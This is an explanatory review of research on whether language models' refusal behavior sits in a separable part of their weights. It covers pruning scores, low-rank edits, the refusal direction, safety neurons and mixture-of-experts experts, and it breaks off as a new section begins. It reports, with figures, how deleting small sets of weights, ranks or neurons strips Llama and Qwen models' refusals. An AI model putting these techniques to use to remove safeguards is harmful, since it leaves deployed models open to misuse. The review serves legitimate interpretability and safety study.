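# Whether safety behavior is localized in a separable part of a language model's weights

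## The question and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, usually billions of numbers that stay fixed while it processes text. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and similar harms. A little further training, even on harmless data, can undo much of that behavior. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, undid it by deleting about 3 percent of the weights, while most of the model's other abilities survived.

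Results like these have led researchers to ask which part of the network produces safety behavior, and whether the weights in that part do much else. They disagree, partly because of the experiments and partly because different papers use "localized" to mean quite different things.

### Weights, activations and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The computing is done by attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform each token's numbers separately. The numbers computed for a given input are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

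Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to refuse. Alignment training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a model that gives helpful, harmless answers and refuses harmful queries. The usual methods are supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

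"Safety behavior" in this literature mostly means refusal. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues, for instance, gave a model 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". This measure is crude because it also counts gibberish from a broken model as a successful attack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second score, for which a separate model judges whether the reply contains harmful content. Performance on everything else (mathematics, reasoning, following harmless instructions) is called utility.

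Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a substitute, also called LoRA, that needs fewer computing resources. The method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The matrices B and A are long and thin, which limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that one or two directions could be enough, where the full matrix allowed 12,288.

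Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward gives a task vector, whatever the fine-tuning method. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that adding or subtracting these vectors can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent with little loss of fluency, and a random vector of the same size had no such effect. A safety task vector is a task vector meant to hold the weight change that makes a model safer.

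Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, with no further training. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general formula θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … for the merged weights, where θ₀ is the shared starting model, each τ is a task vector and each λ sets how strongly to apply it. The shared start matters because separately trained networks may arrange the same functions among their units in different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

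### Rank and projection

A weight matrix is a table of numbers, and so is the change that fine-tuning makes to it. We can count how many entries of the change are nonzero, or how many independent directions it uses, which is called its rank. For example, if the change has columns (3, 4) and (6, 8), all four entries are nonzero, but its rank is one because the second column is twice the first.

Real updates are messier, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to sort them out. It writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces,

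M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the v's likewise, and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Keeping the first few pieces gives the closest approximation to M at that rank. The two-column change above has a single piece, with u = (0.6, 0.8).

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, used this tool to build candidate safety subspaces. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions.) They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, ran the SVD on each matrix of differences, and kept the top k directions as the columns of a matrix U. Multiplying an update by the projection P = UUᵀ gives the part of the update inside the subspace, and the remainder is at right angles to the subspace.

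Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by (3, 4), and the candidate safety direction is (1, 0). U is the single column (1, 0), so the projection matrix P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and P times (3, 4) is (3, 0), the part of the update that lies along the candidate direction. The squared length of the update is 9 + 16 = 25, and the projection keeps 9 of that, or 36 percent. Ponkshe and colleagues call this share the energy-kept ratio, and they compute it the same way for a whole matrix, summing the squares of all entries.

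Whether 36 percent is a lot depends on the size of the space. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps k/d of an update on average. In the two-dimensional example, a random direction would keep half, so the candidate keeps slightly less than chance would predict. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a single random direction keeps about 0.02 percent, so 36 percent would be a striking result. The ratio also measures only size. The part of the update inside the candidate, with length 3, may change the model's answers a great deal and the part outside, with length 4, hardly at all, or the reverse.

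### Three meanings of "localized"

On the sparse-weights reading, safety behavior depends mostly on a small set of individual weights. On the low-rank reading, safety training changes the weights within a subspace with few directions, though each direction may involve every weight in the matrix. The activation reading concerns the model's activations rather than its weights. Harmful and harmless requests produce activations that differ along a particular direction, called the refusal direction, and moving the activations along it switches refusal on or off.

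Wei and colleagues' 3 percent figure refers to a sparse set of weights, and they report a low-rank result separately. Arditi and colleagues made the claim about activations, for 13 open chat models. Researchers who study the weights also disagree about what a "safety region" consists of. Li and colleagues list competing definitions of it as a set of single weights, a set of neurons (whole rows or columns of a matrix), a run of consecutive layers, or a set of entries in LoRA's matrices.

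None of the three claims implies another. For example, a matrix can be sparse without having low rank. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, only 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, but the rank is 1,000, the highest possible. The converse also fails, since a matrix of the same size with a one in every entry has rank one but is not sparse.

Trained models seem to show the same split. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged, but in the four models whose rank the paper reports, the update matrices averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

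Some of this sparsity comes from the number format. Models commonly store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the effect to rounding, which erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. Using a measure designed for BF16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that 36 to 92 percent of weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Rounding may also inflate the rank, because zeroing scattered entries of a low-rank matrix generally raises its rank. The diagonal matrix illustrates the same point without depending on rounding.

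Finding a single direction in activations that controls a behavior doesn't show whether the behavior is localized in the weights either, because thousands of weights across many layers may together write that direction into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues show that blocking the refusal direction is equivalent to a rank-one change in each matrix that writes to the stream. This change is low in rank but not sparse, since it affects every layer and generally nearly every entry of those matrices. An edit that switches a behavior off also may not resemble the change that produced the behavior in training.

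The inference also fails in the other direction. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) write out the effect of a rank-one weight change: replacing W with W + baᵀ adds the vector b to the output, scaled by how well the input matches a. This change pushes activations along a fixed direction at that layer. But each layer can have its own b, later layers transform the push, and no b has to match the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

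In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned small language models on particular subjects, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same input and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, one component at a time. Although fine-tuning could change every weight, five components (attention heads or MLP blocks) recovered over 90 percent of the gain in the likelihood of the right answer on general knowledge and biomedical questions.

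### Four tests

Li and colleagues propose three criteria that a claimed safety region should meet. Reliability means that modifying the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Locality means that modifying it does not affect other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that different sets of safety data lead to the same region. They note that earlier work had verified reliability and locality to some extent but had not checked convergent identifiability.

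Reliability combines necessity (safety fails without the part) and sufficiency (the part can produce safety). A part can meet one without the other, so they need separate tests. The other two tests are specificity, which Li and colleagues call locality, and stability, which they call convergent identifiability.

The test for **necessity** is to remove the part and see whether safety collapses. The control is to remove an equal amount at random, because large enough deletions damage any behavior. The deletion may also fail to remove what the researcher meant to remove. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a network that holds a yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and has the first copy deleted. If the rest of the network reads that copy, performance collapses even though the fact is still available in the second. Performance doesn't change if the rest of the network reads the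 second copy, so the fact looks irrelevant.

Jiang found this in practice, in small models doing tasks such as bracket counting. After one direction was deleted, a freshly trained probe (a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the activations) matched the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until linear probes could no longer recover the fact. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03. Bracket counting is very different from refusal, but any study that deletes one direction and finds that refusal disappears has the same logical form.

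To test **sufficiency**, researchers transplant only that part into a model without the behavior, or train only that part, and see whether safety appears. A successful transplant doesn't guarantee that training the same part will work. Asiaee proves that the extra error of a locally trained model, compared with the fully fine-tuned one, is at most a constant times the sum of two gaps. The first is between the transplanted model and the fully fine-tuned one, and the second is between the transplant and what the trainable weights can imitate. A good location makes the first gap small but doesn't guarantee that the second is small.

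A successful edit at a chosen location is also weaker evidence of localization than it seems. Earlier work had made a model's answers more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the standard edit, the chosen heads beat randomly picked heads by a wide margin. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads at random and found five that each worked just as well alone. Truthfulness is unlikely to be localized in each of five separate heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already argued that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component was necessary for the behavior, or the best one to edit.

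**Specificity** requires that the model keep its utility after the region is removed. This is especially hard to satisfy for safety, because refusing draws on general ability. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model must understand that the request is for a procedure, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply, and much of that is ordinary language competence. If removing a region ruins the model's language ability, refusals will stop, and the attack success rate may rise for reasons unrelated to safety. How much loss of utility to tolerate is a judgment call, and studies set different limits.

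**Stability.** A search for the safety region should identify the same weights whichever safety dataset it uses. Li and colleagues measure this by intersection over union, the number of weights that all the identified regions share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Two regions of 100 weights with 50 in common score 50/150, or one third. Identical regions score 1, but the low end of the scale is better set by chance than by 0. Two random sets, each holding 1 percent of the weights, would score about 0.005, so a score of 0.3 can be well above chance while still far below full agreement.

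If the result is unstable, the method may be picking up quirks of its data, or "safety" may cover several behaviors located in different parts of the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility, at least in activations. The directions for 11 sets of refusals differed, and refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability.

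A part that passes all four tests may not be the only part that would pass them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat uniqueness as a separate claim and use refusal as their worked example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is readable there. If changing those activations changes refusal, they can claim that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient", because erasing it stops refusals and adding it makes a model decline even to list the health benefits of yoga. By the stricter standard, this shows that the direction is a very effective way to control refusal, but not that it is the only mechanism. Joshi and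 colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

### The fuse

A part can pass several of these tests without being the right answer, as the fuse for a house's lighting circuit does. Removing the fuse turns off every lamp, so it passes necessity. The refrigerator, on another circuit, keeps running, so it passes specificity. Electricians who start from different lamps all trace the fault to the same fuse, so it passes stability. But the lamps produce the light, and the fuse is only a point the current has to cross.

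A sufficiency test can distinguish a part that produces safety behavior from one that the behavior merely depends on, but the result depends on which model receives the part. Restoring a deleted part to the aligned model it came from may bring the behavior back even if the rest of the model produces it, just as replacing a fuse restores the light only in a house that already has lamps. Transplanting the part into a base model that never had safety training is a harder test. Even success there would leave open how much of what the behavior requires, such as knowing what fraud is, the base model already had.

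If deleting one part of a language model's weights disabled its safety behavior, that part would matter in practice. An attacker would need only to remove it, and a defender would have reason to protect it. But removing a fuse darkens a house even though the fuse doesn't produce the light. Similarly, deletion experiments alone can show that safety behavior can be interrupted at a particular place in the weights, but not that it resides there.

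### Two inferences at stake

The question has practical weight because people draw conclusions from it, and two of these come up repeatedly.

If safety training changes one part of the weights, and training in mathematics or medicine changes other parts, then merging the models by adding their task vectors should produce a model that has the skills and keeps the safety, since no change overwrites another. The other updates would have projections close to zero in the safety subspace. Results outside safety give this picture some support. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, and that a model built by adding two of them kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes such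 successes to "weight disentanglement", which means roughly that each task vector changes the model's behavior only on its own task's inputs.

The other inference is that if a few weights or directions carry safety, a small change to them can destroy it, whether the change is deliberate or a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the sparsity they found "may help explain why safety is so easily compromised after fine-tuning", and propose using it to measure how brittle a model's safeguards are. They also suggest that making safety-critical regions difficult to isolate could lead to inherently safer models. However, a developer who hoped to preserve safety when merging models would want it kept separate from the model's other abilities.

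## Sparse sets of weights found by pruning

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers do this to shrink models, and they have developed scores that estimate how much removing each weight would harm a model's performance. Wei and colleagues used these scores to look for weights that matter a great deal for refusing and little for anything else. They then deleted those weights and checked whether the model still refused. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, because few other open models had such extensive safety training at the time.

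### How the search works

The search scores every weight on two sets of examples. One set pairs harmful requests with refusals that Llama wrote, and the other pairs ordinary instructions with ordinary answers.

The SNIP score estimates how much the model's loss would change if a given weight were zero. The loss L is low when the model finds the example's response likely, and the gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as the weight W changes. The score is

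I(W) = average of |W · ∂L/∂W| over the examples.

SNIP scores a weight by multiplying it by its gradient and taking the absolute value. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.2 scores only 0.002, because setting it to zero changes it so little. The score relies on the approximation that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes to zero. SNIP also scores each weight separately, so it can miss two weights that can each compensate for the other's removal.

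The Wanda score of a weight is |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, the size of the weight times the overall size of the values that arrive at its input while the model processes the responses. It uses no gradient, so it tracks the weight's effect on the output of its own layer, whether or not that output affects the answer.

A weight with a high safety score may also matter for all kinds of text. Wei and colleagues therefore took the weights with the top q percent of safety scores in each row of a matrix and removed any that were also in the top p percent for utility, a step called the set difference. With p and q both set to 5, only about 2.4 percent of all weights remained, so slightly more than half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights.

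The paper also introduces a low-rank version of the search, called ActSVD. It collects the activations X that enter a layer during the responses and runs a singular value decomposition on the layer's outputs, WX. Projecting W onto the leading directions, with Π = UUᵀ as before, gives ΠW, the rank-limited matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs on those examples. Unlike an ordinary decomposition of W, which treats all inputs alike, ActSVD depends on the inputs that the layer receives on refusals or on harmless answers.

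Running ActSVD on both sets gives a safety projection Πˢ and a utility projection Πᵘ. The part to delete is then

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Reading from the right, Πˢ keeps the part of the layer's output that lies in the main safety directions, and I − Πᵘ discards whatever in that part lies in the main utility directions.

Suppose the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), the utility direction is (1, 0), and the layer outputs (3, 4). This output lies entirely along the safety direction, so Πˢ leaves it unchanged. I − Πᵘ then removes the first coordinate, which leaves (0, 4) as the part to delete. The edited layer outputs (3, 0), which has the same utility component as before, while the component along the safety direction falls from 5 to 1.8. When the safety and utility directions overlap, this method leaves some of the safety component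 in place.

### What happened when the weights were gone

Wei and colleagues measured attack success in three ways. The plain test uses ordinary harmful requests. The suffix test adds a string of text previously optimized to break refusals. The sampling test drops the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), draws five answers and counts a success if any of them is harmful. They measured utility as average accuracy on six standard question sets, on which the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58.

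| What they deleted from the 7-billion model | Plain | Suffix | Sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% of weights, utility subtracted | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 0.86% of weights, utility subtracted | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| Up to 6 of 4,096 ranks, utility subtracted | 71% | 97% | 92% | 0.58 |

Deleting the top safety weights without subtracting utility also ended refusals, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Deleting only the top safety rank lowered it to 0.38. Three of the six question sets offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would average about 0.375. These models had lost nearly everything the tests measure, so deletion without the subtraction fails the specificity test.

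By the same measure, the headline result is a little less specific to safety, because the fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The results in the other two rows of the table are stronger on specificity, since accuracy hardly changes, but weaker on necessity. With 0.86 percent of its weights removed, the model still refused 94 percent of plain requests and gave way only under pressure. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the loss of resistance most clearly. Unmodified, it withstood every precomputed suffix, but after deletions of under 1 percent of its weights, the suffixes worked 82 to 92 percent of the time.

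The rank result has a similar limit. Among the best settings that Wei and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success on plain requests never passed 71 percent. One setting for the 13-billion-parameter model reached 91 percent, but with an accuracy of 0.52. Gentler settings kept accuracy at about 0.61, with attack success of 30 to 41 percent. The edit changed only about 2.5 percent of ranks, but at that size it did not completely separate safety from utility.

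The weights Wei and colleagues found may be mainly the ones that start a refusal. They ran the search once on whole refusals and once on only the opening judgment, the "I am sorry" part, and the two versions worked about equally well. They also measured attack success by checking for stock refusal phrases. If the weights mainly start refusals, deleting them would be enough to change the score, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the weights behind everything else the model does when it handles a harmful request.

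Wei and colleagues also tested a more familiar method, training a probe on each of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the probes were more than 95 percent accurate, and even the worst was 78 percent accurate. Deleting the heads with the best probes gave lower attack success than deleting the weights found by set difference, at every level of accuracy. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the attention layers, so finding it in a head is poor evidence that the head produces refusals.

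Wei and colleagues found that safety and utility overlap less in MLP blocks than in attention layers, so the two behaviors are easier to tell apart in the MLP blocks. They compared the top 5 percent of weights for safety with the top 5 percent for utility in each matrix, and also measured how much the subspace spanned by the leading 100 safety directions overlaps with the one spanned by the leading 100 utility directions. Both measures showed less overlap in the MLP blocks.

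These findings all come from a 2024 paper that tested two sizes of one 2023 model. The paper warns that models with different safety training might behave differently. It also reports that freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning gave little protection, which weakens the case that safety resides in them.

### Ten datasets and ten regions

Li and colleagues ran the stability test in 2026 on models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. They applied each of four published methods to ten sets of harmful requests and measured the overlap of all ten resulting regions at once, as intersection over union.

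SNIP and Wanda select individual weights. SafeNeuron, a 2025 method, selects whole rows or columns of a matrix. It scores each one by how much the model's internal representation changes when it is removed, and keeps those that rank high for every request in a set of harmful requests. NLSR works on LoRA matrices trained to make a model safer and keeps their largest entries. SafeLayer looks for a group of consecutive layers.

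| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA entries | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA entries | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

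Li and colleagues call most of these overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. Whether 0.3 is low depends on what we compare it with. Two random sets of 1 percent each overlap by only about 0.005, since they share 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all weights and together cover 0.0199. With ten random sets, a weight counts as shared only if it is in all ten, so the expected overlap falls to about 10⁻¹⁹. For ten sets of 20 percent, the size NLSR uses, it is about one in ten million. Every overlap in the table, including the 0.01, is therefore far above chance.

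The ten-way score can also be low when the regions share most of their weights. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten regions and 20 are found in no other region. The intersection is 80 and the union is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, which gives a score of 0.29. SNIP got this score on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with regions of 1 percent. A common core of only about 31 weights would give the same score if each remaining weight appeared in nine of the ten regions. So between about 31 and 80 percent of each region was common to all ten, which is a lot of agreement but well short of a single fixed region.

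However, nine of the ten datasets came from a single source, and their average meaning was almost identical. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of those nine lowered the overlap (with utility subtracted) by only 3.3 percent. When Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap dropped by 23.7 percent. The apparent convergence is agreement among samples from one source, which is a weak form of stability.

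Li and colleagues then restricted each dataset to a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, regions overlapped more when the two kinds of harm were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only ten pairs of datasets, and the result for SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28. Part of a "safety region" therefore seems to reflect the topic of the requests, at least for the methods that select individual weights.

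SafeLayer failed in a more basic way, because only the first of its two steps held up. On all ten datasets, the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests began to separate at about the same place in the middle layers. The second step is supposed to find the exact boundaries by scaling groups of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that merely sound bad, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts for Llama 2 because the original code for judging refusals was unavailable. With their own judge, they found peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 instead of the single peak the method relies on. Middle layers do start to distinguish harmful requests, but the exact boundaries are unreliable.

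### What ordinary importance could explain

Random sets are an easy baseline to beat because some weights matter for nearly everything a model writes, and a search for important weights will find many of them whichever examples it uses. Both single-weight scores are proportional to |W|, the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Wanda's score depends on the examples only through the size of each input, so if some inputs are large on almost any text, its ranking will hardly change between datasets. This is probably why Wanda's regions overlap much more across datasets than SNIP's, whose gradients depend on the particular response.

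The results of subtracting utility weights support this reading. With both lists at 1 percent, the overlap between safety regions in the smaller Llama 2 fell from 0.57 to 0.31 for Wanda and from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron. Much of the overlap therefore came from weights that the model also uses for ordinary instructions.

Wei and colleagues' figures provide a rough baseline for the overlap between safety lists. Their top 5 percent lists for safety and utility had slightly more than half their members in common, an intersection over union of about 0.35. Two random lists of that size would score 0.026. Li and colleagues report 0.36 for ten safety lists of the same size on the same model. Any two of those ten must overlap at least that much, and probably overlap a good deal more, so the safety lists share something beyond ordinary importance, but far less than a comparison with chance suggests.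 The cleanest test would run the same search on ten harmless datasets and measure how much the resulting regions overlap, but Li and colleagues used only one utility dataset.

Two regions with few weights in common might still do the same job if the model has several interchangeable ways to produce a refusal. Li and colleagues measured which weights each search selected but did not compare the effects of deleting each region. They offer a few possible explanations for the low overlap: safety may be spread out and depend on the input, it may have a rough location with no sharp edge, or other parts of the network may take over when one part is held fixed. They present their work as a check on consistency and do not dispute that the methods can be useful in particular settings.

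### Safety neurons in English and other languages

"Neuron" has so far meant a row or column of a matrix, but other researchers use the word for a single weight or for one of the numbers that a layer outputs. The newer studies all examine units larger than single weights, and they often test across languages. Translating harmful requests is a convenient way to change their wording while keeping their content.

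The strongest result so far comes from Xie, Shen and colleagues' *Safety Kernel* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B harmful and harmless prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. For each neuron, meaning one output number of a feed-forward layer (MLP block), they computed the difference between its average output on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They scored the neuron by adding the size of this difference to its size relative to how much the output varies anyway. They kept the 5,000 top-scoring neurons for each language and called the ones on all six lists the safety kernel.

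The kernel, the set of neurons shared by all six languages' lists, contains roughly 1,050 neurons in Qwen (0.12 percent of those examined) and 1,360 in Llama (0.15 percent). That is about a fifth of each language's list of 5,000 in Qwen and a quarter in Llama, whereas six random lists would be expected to have no neurons in common. Setting the kernel to zero raised average attack success from 16.4 to 69.1 percent in Qwen and from 26.5 to 71.6 percent in Llama. Doing the same to random neurons, matched in number and in the modules they came from, changed it by less than 3 points. Masking each language's full list raised it to about 77 percent in both models, so the shared neurons account for nearly 90 percent of the effect.

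This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary for safety behavior, and the control is better than in most studies in this area. Whether the neurons are specific to safety is less clear, because the main results include no utility scores for the masked models. A second language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, which should catch gibberish, but a model can lose a lot of ability before it starts producing gibberish. Agreement across languages also doesn't establish agreement across datasets, because the prompts were translations of one another. A neuron that responds to a subject the harmful prompts share could appear in all six lists even if it has no special role in safety.

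Xie and colleagues also tried to induce safety through the kernel. They averaged its activations over English and Chinese refusals, then added the average while the model answered harmful requests in other languages. Attack success fell from 20.2 to 12.0 percent in Qwen, from 36.0 to 30.7 percent in Llama, and from 5.2 to 3.2 percent in Gemma-2-9B. These effects are much smaller than those of deletion, and all three models already had safety training.

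Training gave larger gains. Fine-tuning the models on refusals while changing only the kernel's outputs reduced attack success to 7.5 percent in Qwen and 5.3 percent in Llama. Ordinary LoRA, which could change every output, reduced it to 5.5 and 4.7 percent but lowered mathematics scores more. An equally small set of neurons chosen from English alone reached 8.3 and 6.8 percent, about 1 point worse than the shared neurons. However, the comparison did not include a random set, and Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness showed that random locations can do well once the edit is optimized. The good result may only mean that changing 0.12 percent of the outputs is enough for training to add refusals.

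An earlier study with some of the same authors, *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), reached a different conclusion about what languages share. Zhang, Xie and colleagues ranked neurons (rows and columns of the weight matrices) in the attention layers of the same two models by how much the model's output changed without them. They took the top 3 percent for harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3 percent for harmless ones. Before this removal, more than 90 percent of the neurons in the two groups overlapped.

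Masking the remaining neurons raised attack success by 26 to 37 points, compared with less than 3 points for random neurons. But when Zhang and colleagues masked only the neurons that a language shares with English, attack success in the non-English languages rose by just 6 to 12 points. They describe this increase as comparable to the effect of masking the full sets, and argue that other languages depend strictly on an English safety backbone. Their results don't support that argument, because the shared neurons account for only between a sixth and two fifths of the full effect. This suggests that the rest of each language's set matters more.

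The two studies differ in where they looked, how they scored neurons and what they counted as shared, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together, though, they cast some doubt on the idea of a single safety region. One found a small set of neurons in the feed-forward layers and the other found a small set in the attention layers, so the two sets have no weights in common. Yet in the same models, on the same multilingual benchmark, deleting either set does a lot of damage to refusals. We would expect this if refusals depend on a chain of steps that runs through both kinds of layer, since damage to either part would disrupt the chain.

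Other work suggests that the amount of sharing depends on the languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found that safety neurons overlap more for languages with plenty of training data than for languages with little. Amplifying the English safety neurons also reduced harmful answers in other languages, but by very different amounts. They suggest that amplification fails where a language relies on different neurons, because it strengthens the wrong pattern.

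Safety neurons also seem to overlap more between related languages. In a model that handles both images and text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports an overlap of about 55 to 60 percent among French, Spanish and German, and 30 to 40 percent between Chinese and Indo-European languages. Within one language, the neurons for image risks and text risks overlapped by 70 to 80 percent. English safety neurons therefore also work for other languages, but least reliably for those with little training data, where safety training also tends to be weakest.

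### Attention heads and experts

Safety would be easier to study if it were concentrated in a few larger components, such as attention heads. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing a single attention head made harmful answers 16 times as common. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that heads chosen by probes were poor targets. The results probably differ because probes find heads where information about harm can be read, and removing those heads doesn't necessarily change the answer.

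Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into parts. Each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of the usual one, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. If some experts specialized in safety, the router's choices would show which ones.

*SAFEx* (2025) looks for experts that the router uses heavily on plain harmful requests but not on versions rewritten to get past the model's refusals. It repeats the count on many samples and keeps only the experts it selects consistently. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left 12 of 6,144 experts, and switching them off lowered the refusal rate from 93.6 to 71.6 percent. In three other models, switching off two to five experts lowered the rate by 20 to 22 percentage points.

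These are large effects for so few parts, but the model still refused more than 70 percent of harmful requests without its 12 "safety" experts. The published comparison also lacks a control with other experts that the router uses equally often, and it gives no utility scores after the masking. These omissions matter because switching off heavily used experts could damage a model in general. In Mixtral 8x7B, each layer has only eight experts, so losing one removes an eighth of that layer's feed-forward capacity. The closest thing to a control is a run on Qwen without the repeated sampling, which selected 15 experts. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, so the choice of experts does make a difference, at least in that model.

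Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested more directly whether the experts that the router favors on harmful requests have outputs that influence refusal more than those of randomly chosen experts. The favored experts had more influence in GPT-OSS 20B, but not in Mixtral or a third model, OLMoE. The two studies intervened in different ways, but the Mixtral result is a reason to be cautious about the *SAFEx* figure for the same model.

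Even in GPT-OSS, the apparent specialization depends partly on how many of the router's choices are counted. If we count only its first choice for each token, a few experts stand out as specialists in harmful requests. But the model combines four experts per token, and the first choice gets only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, most of the concentration disappeared.

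They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over many experts and layers. A single expert can account for much of it, but some of it reaches the residual stream by other routes, such as the attention layers. The share from outside the experts seemed to grow when the system prompt included safety instructions, especially in GPT-OSS and Mixtral. The parts of a network that produce a refusal may therefore depend on whether the model is acting on its training alone or also on instructions in its prompt.

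## Refusing, recognizing and producing harm as separate functions

The previous section covered pruning searches for the weights responsible for refusal. But recognizing that a request is harmful, refusing it and producing the harmful answer are different abilities, and each might depend on different weights.

### Weights that support harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that help a model comply with harmful requests once its refusals are disabled. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

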